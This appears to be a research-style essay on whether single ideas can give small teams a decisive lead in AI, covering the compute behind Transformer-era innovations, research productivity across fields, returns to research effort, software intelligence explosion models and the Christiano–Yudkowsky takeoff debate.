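Barnett's figures for the Transformer and Chinchilla come from a list of 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, he estimated the total computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which a well-funded university group could buy.

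Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, but some of those still needed a large cluster to test. For example, one method of splitting a model between chips ran on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. About a dozen of the 36 clearly fit within the limits on both computation and hardware. Seven of the 36 came from universities, though a university could have afforded many more.

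The amount of computation an innovation needed had little to do with its value. Of the 27 innovations that needed a measurable amount, the Transformer needed the fourth least. Training models to predict several tokens at once needed the most, almost 10,000 times as much as the Transformer, and nobody claims a comparable gain for it.

Barnett counts only the computation used in published experiments, so the true totals were higher. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for the Transformer. If its designers had used a hundred times as much computation on work they didn't report, eight H100s could still repeat all of it in about two weeks. Other researchers' failed attempts to replace recurrent networks may have used far more computation, and no published total includes them.

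Josephson is more pessimistic about small groups. His team found that three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x in a model with 165 million parameters. He cites gains of 10x to 50x for the Transformer at large scale. He argues that the largest advances have needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, and may look useless in small experiments.

Josephson's argument doesn't fit the Transformer very well, because an idea can become more valuable with scale and still show a clear gain in a small test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM had already grown from about 6x to 28x by 10¹⁷ FLOP. One of the chips that the Transformer's designers used could do that many operations in about three hours. (The experiments drew on years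 of later work on how to train Transformers, so a test in 2017 might have shown a smaller advantage.) The argument works better for Chinchilla and chain of thought, where a small experiment would have shown almost no benefit.

The affordable share is also shrinking. The computation behind a typical innovation on Barnett's list grew about 2.5x a year, while the computation that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x, so the cost in dollars nearly doubled each year. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Some of the increase may have happened only because researchers had more chips to use, and Barnett expects that they could manage with fewer if they had to.

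### How often do ideas this large appear?

An idea counts toward the base rate if it was public, other developers widely adopted it, and it improved results as much as about 10x or more training computation would have at the largest budgets of its day. It must be a single idea, not a whole recipe, and the gain must apply to a broad range of the field's problems. The count starts at the beginning of 2012 and ends in early 2025 because newer ideas have had less time for independent tests.

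The Transformer is the only clear case. Estimates based on its original paper range from about 5x to 50x, depending on the language and the competing model, and extrapolating from later experiments gives about 80x to 90x at 2017 budgets. Reasoning models probably count, although the central estimate is right at the threshold. AlexNet probably counts too. Nobody has a reliable ratio for it, but the older methods relied on hand-designed features, and ten times the computation would probably not have closed the gap.

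The other four are borderline. Chinchilla's gain is between 8x and 15x, and it came from correcting a mistake. Chain of thought passes easily on school maths but not on most simpler tasks. Attention and residual connections improved greatly on plain versions of the same networks, but much less, or not at all, on the best rival systems.

| Rule | Ideas, 2012 to early 2025 | Per decade |
|---|---|---|
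| Clear cases only | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clear and probable cases | 3 | 2.3 |
| All borderline cases included | 7 | 5.4 |

Three cases in thirteen years imply about a 20% chance of at least one in any given year. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7 per decade. Starting the count in 2012 also raises the estimate, since people start such histories in that year because of AlexNet. Starting a year later leaves two cases in twelve years.

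Muon, a newer optimiser, falls well short on the same test, even if it is worth the 2x claimed in a forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. The comment also describes a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, between families of models from 2021 onwards. This may well be right, but those families differ in many ways, so the gain doesn't count as the result of one idea.

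The count could also be too low, because it misses any breakthroughs that companies have kept secret. Amodei's remark that leading companies find a 10x improvement "every once in a while" suggests that some exist. But he gives no number and doesn't say whether those ideas took little effort to find.

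## How has progress per researcher changed as fields have grown?

Machine learning research grew greatly between AlexNet in 2012 and the reasoning models of 2024, but there is no sign that very large ideas became more common. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received about 1,700 papers in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025. If large ideas came at a constant rate, each one took far more research than the one before. Machine learning has had too few such ideas to establish a trend, but other fields have longer records.

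### Chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and later it takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

The researcher count is research spending divided by the average income of American men with a university degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when that income is $50,000 counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment. It also gives less weight to less skilled researchers, because they earn less.

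A well-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or about 35% growth a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed roughly the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

| Field and measure of effort | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
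| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18x | 18x |
| Corn, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23x | 52x |
| Corn, crop protection included | 1969–2009 | 5.3x | 12x |
| Cotton, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 10.6x | 3.8x |
| Cotton, crop protection included | 1969–2009 | 1.7x | None (rose about 1.7x) |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9x | 5x |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14x | 4.8x |
| Cancer, counting all papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5x | 1.2x |
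| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23x | 41x |

The size of the fall in progress per researcher depends heavily on what counts as effort. For cotton, including research on pesticides and herbicides turns a large fall into a rise. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to about 350-fold. The highest figures come from counting only Intel, or Intel and AMD, which is misleading because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Counting papers is also risky, since researchers may now publish more papers for the same amount of work.

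Missing data would usually exaggerate the fall in research productivity. If the data omit small companies that worked on chips in 1971, early effort looks too low and early research looks too productive. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that have since disappeared, but they accept that the problem could remain.

The decline wasn't always steady. Research productivity for new drugs had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s, then fell.

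Research productivity also appears to have fallen across the whole economy, although this estimate depends on a rough measure of total innovation. A decline in every established field wouldn't by itself imply this, because researchers could keep overall productivity constant by opening up new technologies. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later found similar declines among companies in Germany and China. An essay for the OECD reports that technological progress in American farming has also slowed by broader measures, and that climate and pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

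### Is steady percentage growth a fair standard?

Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* that these results are about exponential growth rather than ideas. Bloom and colleagues partly agree. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and say that a title about exponential growth getting harder would in some ways have been more accurate for their paper.

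Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that because a chip has more than 30 million times as many transistors after 25 doublings, it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes about 25 times as many researchers as the first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold and the number of researchers 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher was adding over 160,000 times as many transistors per year.

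Measuring progress in percentages suits machine learning, where compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, but it doesn't suit every field. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so for medicine Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved. They still find declines in research productivity, so the choice of percentages probably doesn't explain the whole result.

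### Do large sciences replace their leading ideas more slowly?

Researchers in a larger field could also become worse at noticing good ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, its most-cited papers take a larger share of new citations and are harder to displace.

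The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields that published about 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers roughly doubled, from 8.6% to 16.7%.

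Chu and Evans suggest that researchers in large fields can't read everything, so they cite papers that everyone already knows. It is then hard for a new idea to gain an audience, because so many others appear at the same time. If this is right, it weakens the argument that a crowded field will quickly find any large gain, because even with thousands of people looking, a good idea could be in a paper that few of them read.

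However, even if every researcher read every paper, the leading papers would also change less often if the field had already found its best ideas, as in the model of random draws. Citation data can't easily separate the two explanations, and they can't show whether unnoticed papers contained anything valuable.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, used citations differently, to measure whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. A paper's score is an average over all later papers that cite it or anything in its reference list. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the new paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the older work. If six later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both, and one cites only the older work, the score is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3.

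Between 1945 and 2010, average disruption scores fell by more than 90% in every broad area of science studied. But the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same. Taken at face value, this means science was producing about as many breakthroughs as before, from far more research.

In a 2024 reanalysis, Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the decline in scores to errors in the data. A paper with no references recorded in the database automatically gets the maximum score of 1, because later papers can't cite any of its references. Missing references were more common for older papers, and Holst and colleagues found that most of the original documents did have references. A plotting mistake had also left these papers out of the graphs, which made the problem hard to spot.

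A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true average is always zero, but 35% of early papers and 4% of recent ones have missing references. The measured average would fall from 0.35 to 0.04, a drop of nearly 90%, even though the science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they allow for such papers. Reference lists have also become longer, which lowers the score by giving later authors more chances to cite something on the list. Because the size of the decline, and even its existence, is so uncertain, the study adds little to the evidence from chips and crops.

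### How fast has machine learning research grown?

How fast the field has grown depends on where one draws its boundary. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by about 26% a year between 2014 and 2025. Staff at the leading AI companies grew much faster, by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The staff estimates include all employees, such as lawyers and salespeople, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

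Computation for experiments grew at least as fast. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation for experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and the rest for final training runs. Researchers' pay is estimated at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, so computation is probably the larger expense.

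### How sensitive are returns to research effort?

Returns to research effort are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, the returns equal the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's yearly growth factor.

Suppose effort grows 1.5x a year. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the usual estimate for language models, the returns are log 3 / log 1.5, or 2.7. If efficiency grows 1.24x a year, the rate for public model recipes in the small-scale experiments on 2019–2025 methods, the returns are 0.53. The table also includes Anson Ho's guess that efficiency grows 10x a year, and a faster growth rate for effort.

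| Efficiency growth per year | Returns if effort grows 1.5x a year | Returns if effort grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24x | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 3x | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10x | 5.7 | 2.1 |

These estimates differ by a factor of almost 30, and a reasonable person might use any of the growth rates in the table. Measuring effort by the growth in NeurIPS submissions would give even higher returns, about 4.8 if efficiency grows 3x a year.

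The formula also assumes that effort has always grown at the same rate. If effort had tripled every year, two-thirds of all the work ever done would have been done in the latest year. That may be roughly true of work inside a young company, but the company also uses decades of public research. Including that older work makes cumulative effort grow more slowly, at least at first, which raises the estimated returns.

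A field can have high returns to research, measured as growth in output divided by growth in research effort, even while its research productivity falls. Chips are the clearest example. Transistor numbers grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 6.8%, so returns were about 5, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. Crop yields grew about 1.5% a year while spending on seed research grew 4.5% to 7.9%, depending on the crop, so returns were about 0.2 to 0.3. Both industries needed more researchers to keep growing at the same rate, but chip makers got far more from each doubling of effort.

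### Why does a value of 1 matter when AI does the research?

While people do the research, progress can still be fast with returns below 1 if companies keep hiring. The threshold of 1 becomes important if AI systems take over the work, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems, which can then improve the software further.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with a simple model in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. With returns of r, the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers are doing that work, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

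If r is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 30 days.

| Returns | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
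| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 |

With returns of 3, the model implies infinitely many doublings in about 81 days. Physical limits would lower the returns long before that, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Progress in the top row slows down, but a 32-fold gain in 300 days is still very fast.

Each doubling takes more work than the one before in all three rows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can still accelerate if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

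### What returns have researchers estimated?

In their 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho describe several ways to estimate returns and apply them to software, among other cases. Eth and Davidson report central estimates from Epoch AI, where all three worked, of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how little data game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so returns there could be above or below 1.

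Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general. They divide the 28% yearly improvement that Sherry and Thompson found in the median algorithm family by the growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. But the 28% applies to problems with a billion items. The estimate would be about 2 with the 15% figure for a million items, and less than 1 with the 6% figure for a thousand.

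They then raise their estimate to a best guess of about 1 to 4, to allow for gains that the efficiency data don't include, such as better training after the main run and new abilities. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips is fixed, because companies made these gains while buying more chips. These adjustments rest largely on judgement, and the final range runs from well below 1 to well above it.

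The image recognition estimate measures the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers in the model depends on the cost of running one. The two costs are connected because companies can use cheaper training to build more capable systems, but they needn't fall at the same rate.

In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho makes two criticisms of such estimates that pull in opposite directions. Many of them assume that efficiency grows 3x a year, which he now thinks is too slow. By the simple formula, moving from 3x to 10x would roughly double the returns. (He warns that progress may have sped up recently, in which case the higher rate shouldn't be combined with older data on effort.)

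His other, more damaging criticism is that the usual models attribute all of the measured gain to research effort, alone or combined with experiments, although much of it may have come from using the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule with larger training budgets. If those budgets stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too, no matter how many AI researchers were working.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that if progress would have been half as fast with training computation held constant, the estimate of r would also halve. An estimate of 1.6 would become 0.8, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an acceleration.

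The figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest a correction of about this size. Cunningham and colleagues summarise them as efficiency growing about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the largest budgets. If effort grows 3x a year, the returns to effort are 0.37 at small scale and 0.83 at the largest budgets. These rates exclude most gains from better data and later training, so the true returns could be higher at both scales.

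But past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers would do with a fixed budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had a strong incentive to look for ideas that work best in large training runs, since they expected their budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for ideas that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. We don't know how many such ideas there are. Ho suspects they are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would probably have found them already. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of computation would prevent an extreme acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

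Companies currently improve their training data partly by paying human experts, which won't work once AI systems are better than the experts. Forethought expects this to slow progress without changing whether it accelerates. If every doubling takes 50% longer, doubling times of 30, 19 and 12 days become 45, 28.5 and 18 days, which still get shorter. This argument assumes that every doubling is delayed by the same percentage. If better data became harder and harder to produce, the returns would fall.

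### Did the researchers or the computers do it?

The numbers of chips and researchers have grown at similar rates, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Suppose research effort is L^a × E^(1−a), where L is the number of researchers, E is the computation for experiments, and a is the importance of researchers. If L and E both triple, effort triples whatever the value of a, so years of such data would fit a = 0.1 and a = 0.9 equally well.

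The two values give very different forecasts once AI can do the researchers' work. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises almost eightfold with a = 0.9. With a = 0.1, it rises by only about 26%, because most of the new researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

The real situation could be worse than this formula implies if every experiment needs some minimum amount of computation, because beyond some point extra researchers would add nothing. It could also be better, since skilled researchers can choose more informative experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computation each experiment needs, although researchers may need to test their ideas on ever larger models.

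Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by studying how leading companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computation, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computation and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

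### Is AI speeding up its own development fast enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close current systems are to an acceleration that could sustain itself without more people or chips. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the returns to research effort, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

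The returns are taken to be log 3 / log 3, or 1, because efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Data on the training of past models imply that a tenfold increase in efficiency is worth about 15 points on the index.

From these figures, they calculate that each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

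The best available estimate is that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The estimate applies that gain to a different model, Opus 4.8, and spreads it over the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and a model from February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

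On these numbers, AI isn't yet speeding up its own development fast enough. But this conclusion depends on the returns being close to 1. If we replace their 3x efficiency growth with Ho's guess of 10x, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If we use the 2.5x from Gundlach and colleagues, the threshold rises to about 18%.

Effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If that counts as research effort, the same rate of progress implies lower returns. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this computation. The benefit per point has probably been rising too, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the current effect.

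Even an acceleration that passes the threshold could be short if AI can improve only some parts of training, because the other parts would soon limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check an improvement quickly and cheaply.

The NanoGPT speedrun fits this expectation. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. Those results come from a single run on a small model that many people had already tuned, so agents might have more room to improve a less-tuned system.

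## Could one idea put a small team far ahead of a large field?

If AI systems take over more of the research, the companies with the most chips and the best models should benefit first. A small team could still overtake them if it found an idea that made those advantages matter much less. MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published conversations from late 2021 in which he and Christiano argued about how likely this is. They treated it as part of a larger question about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world.

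### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument has four premises:

1. If a task is worth a lot of money, many people usually try to get better at it.
2. Those people take the easy gains early, so a later gain of the same size needs more work.
3. A new approach usually starts out worse than the established one, then improves faster.
4. In a large field, people notice the new approach and invest heavily in it before it overtakes.

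He concludes that when many people work on something, sudden leads by small teams make up only a small share of progress. These claims are about what usually happens, so a single counterexample doesn't refute them.

The third and fourth premises make up the overtaking argument, which is about a new approach overtaking an old one. Christiano thinks this happened with solar power, digital computers, cars and deep learning. In a small field, people may ignore the new approach until it beats the old one. In a large field, people start spending a significant fraction of the old approach's budget on it well before then, which gives everyone some warning.

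How much warning they get depends on how fast the new approach catches up. Suppose it starts at a tenth of the leader's performance. If its performance relative to the leader's doubles each year, it draws level after about 3.3 years. If the ratio grows tenfold each year, catching up takes one year, and if it grows a thousandfold, four months. The overtaking argument therefore rules out surprises only if new approaches catch up fairly slowly and people can see the early versions.

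Christiano accepted that the early versions can be secret. A private project might do 20 researcher-years of work before announcing anything, and outsiders would then see a sudden jump. He thought this was becoming less common.

Christiano defines a fast takeoff as world output doubling within one year before it has ever doubled over a complete four-year period. (Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3% or 4% in recent years.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. In comments on the conversations, he put it at around 30%, with 10–20% for the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines.

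Christiano also guessed that big jumps produce about 10% of progress on algorithmic problems people care about, measured on a log scale. This is close to the 14% that AI Impacts found for large, robust jumps across its technology trends, although the two figures are based on different definitions of a jump.

### Has a fourfold gain become surprising?

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, looked for a prediction that would separate the two views. Christiano said he would be very surprised to see, within a few years, a clever innovation that helped as much as using four times the computation and took little work compared with everything people had already done on the problem.

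He admitted that the Transformer was evidence against his view. During the conversation, he read its original paper as showing a gain of about 100x for English-to-German translation and 10x for English-to-French, and said the size surprised him. The German figure was probably too high, but even the 6x gain over the best earlier single model is more than fourfold, so the Transformer is still evidence against his view.

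Since then, at least three more ideas have probably passed the threshold: chain-of-thought prompting, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models. The first two appeared in early 2022, too soon to count against a prediction about what would be surprising in a few years. Reasoning models came later, but large companies developed them, and we don't know how much work they took.

So large gains have continued, though Christiano's view would suggest they should have stopped. His view about who finds them has been more accurate, since all three ideas came from leading companies. The chain-of-thought team was small, but it needed its employer's enormous models.

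### Yudkowsky's case for a missing idea

Yudkowsky told Christiano and colleagues that general AI would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four. He didn't think developers would build it by making existing networks larger and adding many shallow improvements.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection changes animals by adding genes, and it can't have added many in the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet brains that evolved to make stone axes and outwit other humans can also design nuclear reactors. He infers that some small changes to a mind's design improve it at a huge range of tasks, and that AI researchers could find one.

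In their discussion of Christiano's essay on takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether a slightly worse design should have only slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, about 0.005% of the neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001 times as large, their number grows about 22,000-fold, so a difference of 0.2% can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Self-improving AI could have a similar threshold, such as the point at which returns to research effort exceed 1.

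He made the same point about impact. As far as he knew, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answered that earlier systems could do almost as well at anything the first dangerous system can do. If one system could improve itself to an extreme level in a day, then years earlier another system should have been able to do it in a month.

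Yudkowsky also doubts that investors can see which path is best. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. If the best route to general AI is a secret, one group could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million, even while the rest of the industry spends far more on other kinds of AI. He thinks important technologies often start as unusual prototypes at the edge of a large field.

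### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, gave the most direct reply based on base rates. He argued that if millions of people had been overlooking a few enormous ideas, technology would have advanced in much larger jumps than it did, including in computer science, where AI's ideas come from. He told Christiano and colleagues that a huge jump from a secret algorithm, with no worse versions before it, would be a "separate, additional miracle".

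By "additional" he meant that AI that helps improve chips and software could produce a dramatic acceleration without such a jump. Someone who also expects a very rare kind of breakthrough at about the same time has to multiply two probabilities. For example, if the acceleration has a 50% chance and the breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening alongside it, the chance of both is only 2.5%. However, Yudkowsky doesn't think of them as separate events, because the missing insight could itself start the acceleration.

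Shulman also disputes the evidence from evolution. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky about why other animals hadn't become more intelligent, Shulman started from claims that IQ correlates at 0.6 or more with success as a scientist or doctor, but at only about 0.2 with success at simple manual work. For animals such as elephants and orcas, the correlation between intelligence and reproductive success might be 0.1 or 0.05 (these figures are only illustrations), so selection for intelligence would have been much weaker.

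Christiano argues similarly that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build technology, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. If evolution had done the same, the gap between chimpanzees and humans might have closed gradually.

A critic of this argument suggested that culture might become useful abruptly regardless of what evolution selects for. If each person who learns a skill has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the first mistake comes at the tenth handover on average. At 95%, it comes at the twentieth, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill lasts. But another commenter pointed out that some skills are harder to copy than others. Skills might therefore start to last at different times, so that culture as a whole becomes useful more gradually.

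### Where does the field end?

Christiano's rule applies only to crowded fields, so no breakthrough could disprove it if people could redefine the field afterward. A defender could respond to any surprise breakthrough by saying that AI was crowded but few people were working on the new method.

Christiano responds by defining fields by task instead of method. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He says this sometimes happens but accounts for a minority of progress.

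This explains why Christiano wasn't very impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky had pointed out that other companies were investing billions in better software at the time. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano replied that investment in software in general doesn't show how hard it is to improve at Go. He expects this kind of jump when a large laboratory takes on a task where a lone programmer had held the record.

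People can disagree about how crowded a task is, even when the task is fixed. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play. One estimate suggested it needed about a quarter as much play as MuZero, a strong DeepMind program. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the area. Christiano replied that MuZero hadn't held the record on that test and didn't seem to have been optimised for it. If DeepMind had tried hard to improve on MuZero there and failed, he would have given a similar-sized project only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

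So the same fourfold gain could be strong evidence against Christiano's prediction or almost no evidence, depending on how many people had seriously worked on the task. The prediction is testable only if someone names the task and estimates that effort before the result comes in.

### A steeper slope without a jump

A new idea can also speed up a field's progress without causing an immediate jump in performance. Suppose an old method improves by 20% a year and a new one, now equally good, improves by 60%. After five years, the old method would be 2.5 times as good as today and the new one about 10.5 times as good. A forecast that extended the old trend would be too low by a factor of about four.

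When a critic made this argument, Christiano replied that it seemed broadly compatible with his own view. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, but fairly unlikely within five. Past cases also support the critic's argument. AI Impacts found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 trends, and much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only as training budgets grew.

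A steeper slope helps a small team less than a jump, though, because competitors have years to copy the method and can spend more on it.

Another critic thought the slow start made a surprise more likely, because the first cars were so bad that people with money in horses could safely ignore them. Few people were investing in cars, so there was also plenty of room for rapid improvement once money moved over. Christiano agrees that new methods often replace old ones this way, but he thinks it happened slowly with cars, with many bad ones before there were good ones. So they disagree about how long the period of bad versions lasts and whether enough people are watching.

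### Does crowding follow from smooth progress?

Christiano's critics also question which way the causation runs, since a field that offers many small, dependable gains may attract more people.

For example, suppose every project in one field improves its product by 1%, while in another field one project in a hundred multiplies performance by about 2.7 and the rest achieve nothing. The average gain per project is the same on a log scale. A company that funds ten projects can expect to improve its product by about 10% in the first field, but has about a 90% chance of getting nothing in the second. Most companies would prefer the first field, so it would become crowded and its progress would look smooth, even though the ideas available in each field would be the same as before.

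If many people work on AI because larger training runs reliably give better results, the size of the field is evidence about today's methods, but much weaker evidence that no better method exists. Yudkowsky similarly complains that researchers may be paid to work where results are predictable instead of looking for the next Transformer.

Following a single field as it grows can help separate cause from effect, but this evidence gives Christiano only modest support. Gains in the NanoGPT speedrun became smaller as more people optimised the same code, but early contestants were also catching up with published methods. In machine learning as a whole, very large ideas have been too rare to show whether they become smaller as the field grows.

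### What about start-ups?

Start-ups sometimes beat much larger companies, which is why investors back them. If a few people can take a market from a company with thousands of engineers, perhaps a few researchers can outdo much larger teams in AI.

Counting the start-ups that fail is part of the answer. If start-ups as a group returned 100% a year and other companies returned 5%, investors would clearly be overlooking a lot of good ideas. If start-ups returned 10%, their few huge successes would look more like ordinary compensation for risk. But the critic who raised start-ups replied that average returns don't settle the matter, because one start-up in a thousand could still transform an industry even if investors price the risk perfectly.

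Christiano answers that rapid, unpredictable progress by start-ups accounts for a very small share of all technological progress. What a start-up is making also matters. A handful of people can produce a hit video game, but companies developing self-driving cars have needed billions of dollars for engineers and equipment. Neolabs are somewhere in between, with small teams and large budgets.

### A future method that needs little research

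Byrnes revived Yudkowsky's side of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the most powerful AI to come from a method, not yet developed, that learns more like the human brain. He guesses that once this method does anything impressive, reaching superhuman AI might take only 0 to 30 more researcher-years. Byrnes reasons that people learned farming, mathematics and rocket science with essentially the same brains, so a fairly simple way of learning must be enough for all of them.

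If he is right, the overtaking argument is much weaker. A team of 15 could do 30 researcher-years of work in two years. A company that moved 300 researchers onto the method could in principle do the same work in about five weeks, although research rarely divides up that neatly. Heavy investment would then reduce the warning time rather than provide warning. The whole gap is also about the size of the secret projects that Christiano accepts can still produce surprises.

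But the 0 to 30 figure is a guess, and machine learning's largest ideas so far haven't followed this pattern. A few people produced the first Transformer, but much larger groups then spent years making it work at scale. Byrnes could reasonably reply that these ideas belonged to a different kind of AI, but that leaves him without close precedents.

In a thread under short posts by Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, one participant asked why a new method wouldn't also arrive gradually, with a poor version first. Reasoning models seem to have done so. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. Companies also test ideas on small models first, which spreads out the gains. (On the other hand, they run their largest training runs only occasionally, which can make progress look jumpier.)

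The participant gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough within a single month would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. They gave about a 40% chance to a slower version, in which a change of method during the previous year is speeding up progress when very powerful AI arrives, though they were quite uncertain about this figure. Both figures include breakthroughs at large companies, so neither is the chance that a small team wins.

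In a related discussion, a commenter estimated that if human-level AI arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that scaled-up language models will be the main method, which leaves a 35% chance for something else. But the commenter expected developers to reach each milestone first with a lot of computation, and only later find ways to do it with less. This would favour large companies even if the final method could run on a modest computer.

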